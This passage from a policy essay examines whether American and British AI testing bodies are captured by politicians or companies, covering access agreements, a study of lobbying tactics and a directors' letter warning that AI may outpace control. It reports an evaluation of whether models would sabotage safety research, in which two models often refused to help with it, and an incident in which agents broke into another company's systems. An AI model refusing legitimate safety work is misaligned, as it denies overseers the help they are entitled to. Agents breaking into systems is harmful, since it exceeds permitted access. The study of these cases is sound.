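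Coordination had been poor. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes two major decisions in mid-2026 in which the centre was barely involved. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff and Bessent, as well as the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

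Transformer is not a neutral observer, because it wants a stronger centre and its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also paid for much of the Horizon fellowship scheme. Its account still fits what other outlets reported about the same months. If it is accurate, industry influence operated at a higher level than the centre, since an executive who can phone the president has little need to win over a testing unit with a budget of $10 million a year.

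Company leaders do have that kind of access. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the president announced his new AI task force the week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" undermines trust in its oversight of AI. But not all the companies benefited. The government took Anthropic's models offline and removed Collin Burns as the centre's director, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic. If the industry controlled the government, it would presumably have at least kept the models from being taken offline.

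The centre is best described as under political control, with some company leaders influencing the politicians and others losing out. Its specialists seem to have more freedom in their daily work, but politicians control whether anyone reads the results or acts on them. Two sources told Transformer that the specialists were still testing models and doing research much as they had under the previous administration.

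Congress could make such changes harder. In June 2026, a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's present tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. It would also require a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. Under a statute, a president could still appoint a loyal director, but critics could judge an order like the one in June against the centre's purpose as set out in law.

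### Counting capture in news reports

Lutnick's complaint about regulation resembles an argument that companies often make. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue such tactics in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles were published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

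The two most common groups of patterns were narrative capture and what the researchers call elusion of law. Narrative capture especially involved claims that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape. Elusion of law covers violations and contentious readings of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. The researchers also describe revolving doors, political donations, officials who own shares in regulated companies, and retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers.

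The figure of 249 can't be turned into a rate of capture. The average of about two and a half instances per article depends on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbyists and journalists are both most active during summits and when legislators are finishing a law, so articles from those weeks will contain more about lobbying than articles from other times. Reporters also write about public disputes more readily than quiet meetings, and several newspapers may cover the same speech. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a sample of policy decisions, including ones that nobody reported, and would have to check which ones companies had tried to influence.

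The instances also don't prove that the tactics worked. An executive's argument to a reporter that a rule will stifle innovation might be sincere, correct or ignored. One of the researchers acknowledged, in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The researchers define capture as the process by which public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people, but many of the patterns they count are attempts to start that process. Breaking copyright law, for instance, need not involve influencing a regulator.

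The catalogue is more useful as a guide to where to look for corporate influence. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that agenda-setting was the most important route to influence in AI policy, and Birhane and colleagues found that narratives about regulation were among the most common patterns in the press. The interviews and the press analysis therefore raise the same concern, that companies influence how officials think about a problem before anyone drafts a rule. Lutnick's words could be an example, or they could reflect what he and the president already believed, and we can't tell which from news articles.

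### What access agreements give each side

An institute that can't require companies to share their models also has to consider how its publications will affect the next agreement. The UK government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with the AI Security Institute. The institute's research partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared access to data and joint publications. Its subjects include monitoring a model's written reasoning, how people relate to AI socially and emotionally, and AI's effects on the economy.

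The last two subjects are close to the public's worries about relationships and jobs, which get little space in the institute's own research agenda, so it's good that someone is studying them. But DeepMind makes the products in question, and a joint paper normally needs the consent of everyone who signs it. An unwelcome result could therefore appear late or in milder words, although nobody has reported this happening.

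The detailed terms for testing do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may delay, edit or veto a report. The UK institute's publications suggest that it has some freedom over what it reports. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of Anthropic's models, one of them an unreleased version, often refused to help with such research. The institute published this finding and named the models, although the result was unflattering to Anthropic.

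The AI Security Institute had been running tests for two years before it published its first analysis of trends across them, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, the Commerce Department removed a section about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May 2026 without explanation, according to Transformer.

Either a developer or a government can interrupt the arrangement. A developer can refuse to share its next model, and in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British testers. The people who will use the models are not party to these agreements and cannot enforce them.

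Tests have led companies to change their products. NIST reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made because of American and British testing. According to CyberScoop, the work with OpenAI uncovered two new vulnerabilities. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, but Transformer found none credited to the American centre. These accounts come largely from the companies, which have little reason to mention faults they did not fix.

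Britain's AI Security Institute officially aims to help companies in this way. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for its work with developers: to help governments understand AI's risks, and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Both purposes can serve the public, but they conflict when a finding would inform the government or the public but embarrass the developer, and the institute needs access to that developer's next model.

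No public record appears to show that an institute's test stopped or delayed a release. The White House delayed GPT-5.6, and the American centre played little part in that decision. The lack of delays doesn't prove that the institutes have failed, because fixing a fault before release is often better than postponing the release. It matters more when a developer can't fix the fault quickly. If testers found that a chatbot made lonely people dependent on it, for example, there might be no patch, and the institute could only try to persuade the company to wait.

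Access agreements limit the institutes' independence, but they are hard to describe as capture. Both institutes have relied on companies' cooperation from the beginning, so policy did not shift away from a more independent arrangement. A critic could argue that governments chose voluntary access because companies wanted it, but would need records of how the governments decided.

### Parliament's questions and the November letter

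British MPs have had trouble getting answers about the institute's work. The Business and Trade Committee wanted to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. When the institute finally replied in September 2026, it offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. The meeting would have been an obvious chance for elected politicians to ask why jobs, one of the public's main worries about AI, are not a separate theme of the institute's research.

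After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, a second committee, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident. In April, an MP had asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, and described how the institute gathers evidence on the risks. This was much like Richard Olney's expectation that a weak railway commission would satisfy demands for supervision, except that here a minister, rather than a company, cited the weak body. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that by October the institute was "treading a delicate path" as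 calls for regulation grew louder.

The government's position changed on 30 November, when Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read from a letter that the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him the day before. The prime minister's office published the full four-page letter that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be accelerating development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The Straits Times reports that they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will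 work on more powerful systems.

This is good evidence that the institute's need for access hasn't silenced it. Its directors told the prime minister, and then the public, that the safety methods of the companies they test may not be good enough. A warning about the whole field is less risky than a damning report on one company's model, since no single developer has a special reason to withdraw, but a captured institute would still not be expected to give one.

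The letter is weaker evidence that the institute changed the government's mind. Burnham told the committee that he had taken considerable advice and had been holding conversations to prepare for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The letter arrived only a day before a carefully prepared statement, so it was probably part of the announcement rather than its cause.

Burnham had also spoken to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and said that some people in the industry thought government intervention was needed. Safety researchers and at least some companies were therefore asking for similar things, as in Yandle's alliances of bootleggers and Baptists. Many voters were too, since most people in Britain and America tell pollsters they want more control over AI. A record of what each company asked Burnham for would help show whose version of control he adopted.

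He proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves humanity. The independent experts might work inside the companies, where they could learn things the British testers don't know, such as how developers train their leading models. But they would also be in daily contact with the people they were checking, in the conditions Kwak thought most likely to produce cultural capture. At the hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company. An expert working inside Anthropic could see more than the institute does now, but the public would learn of it only if the expert also had the right to publish.
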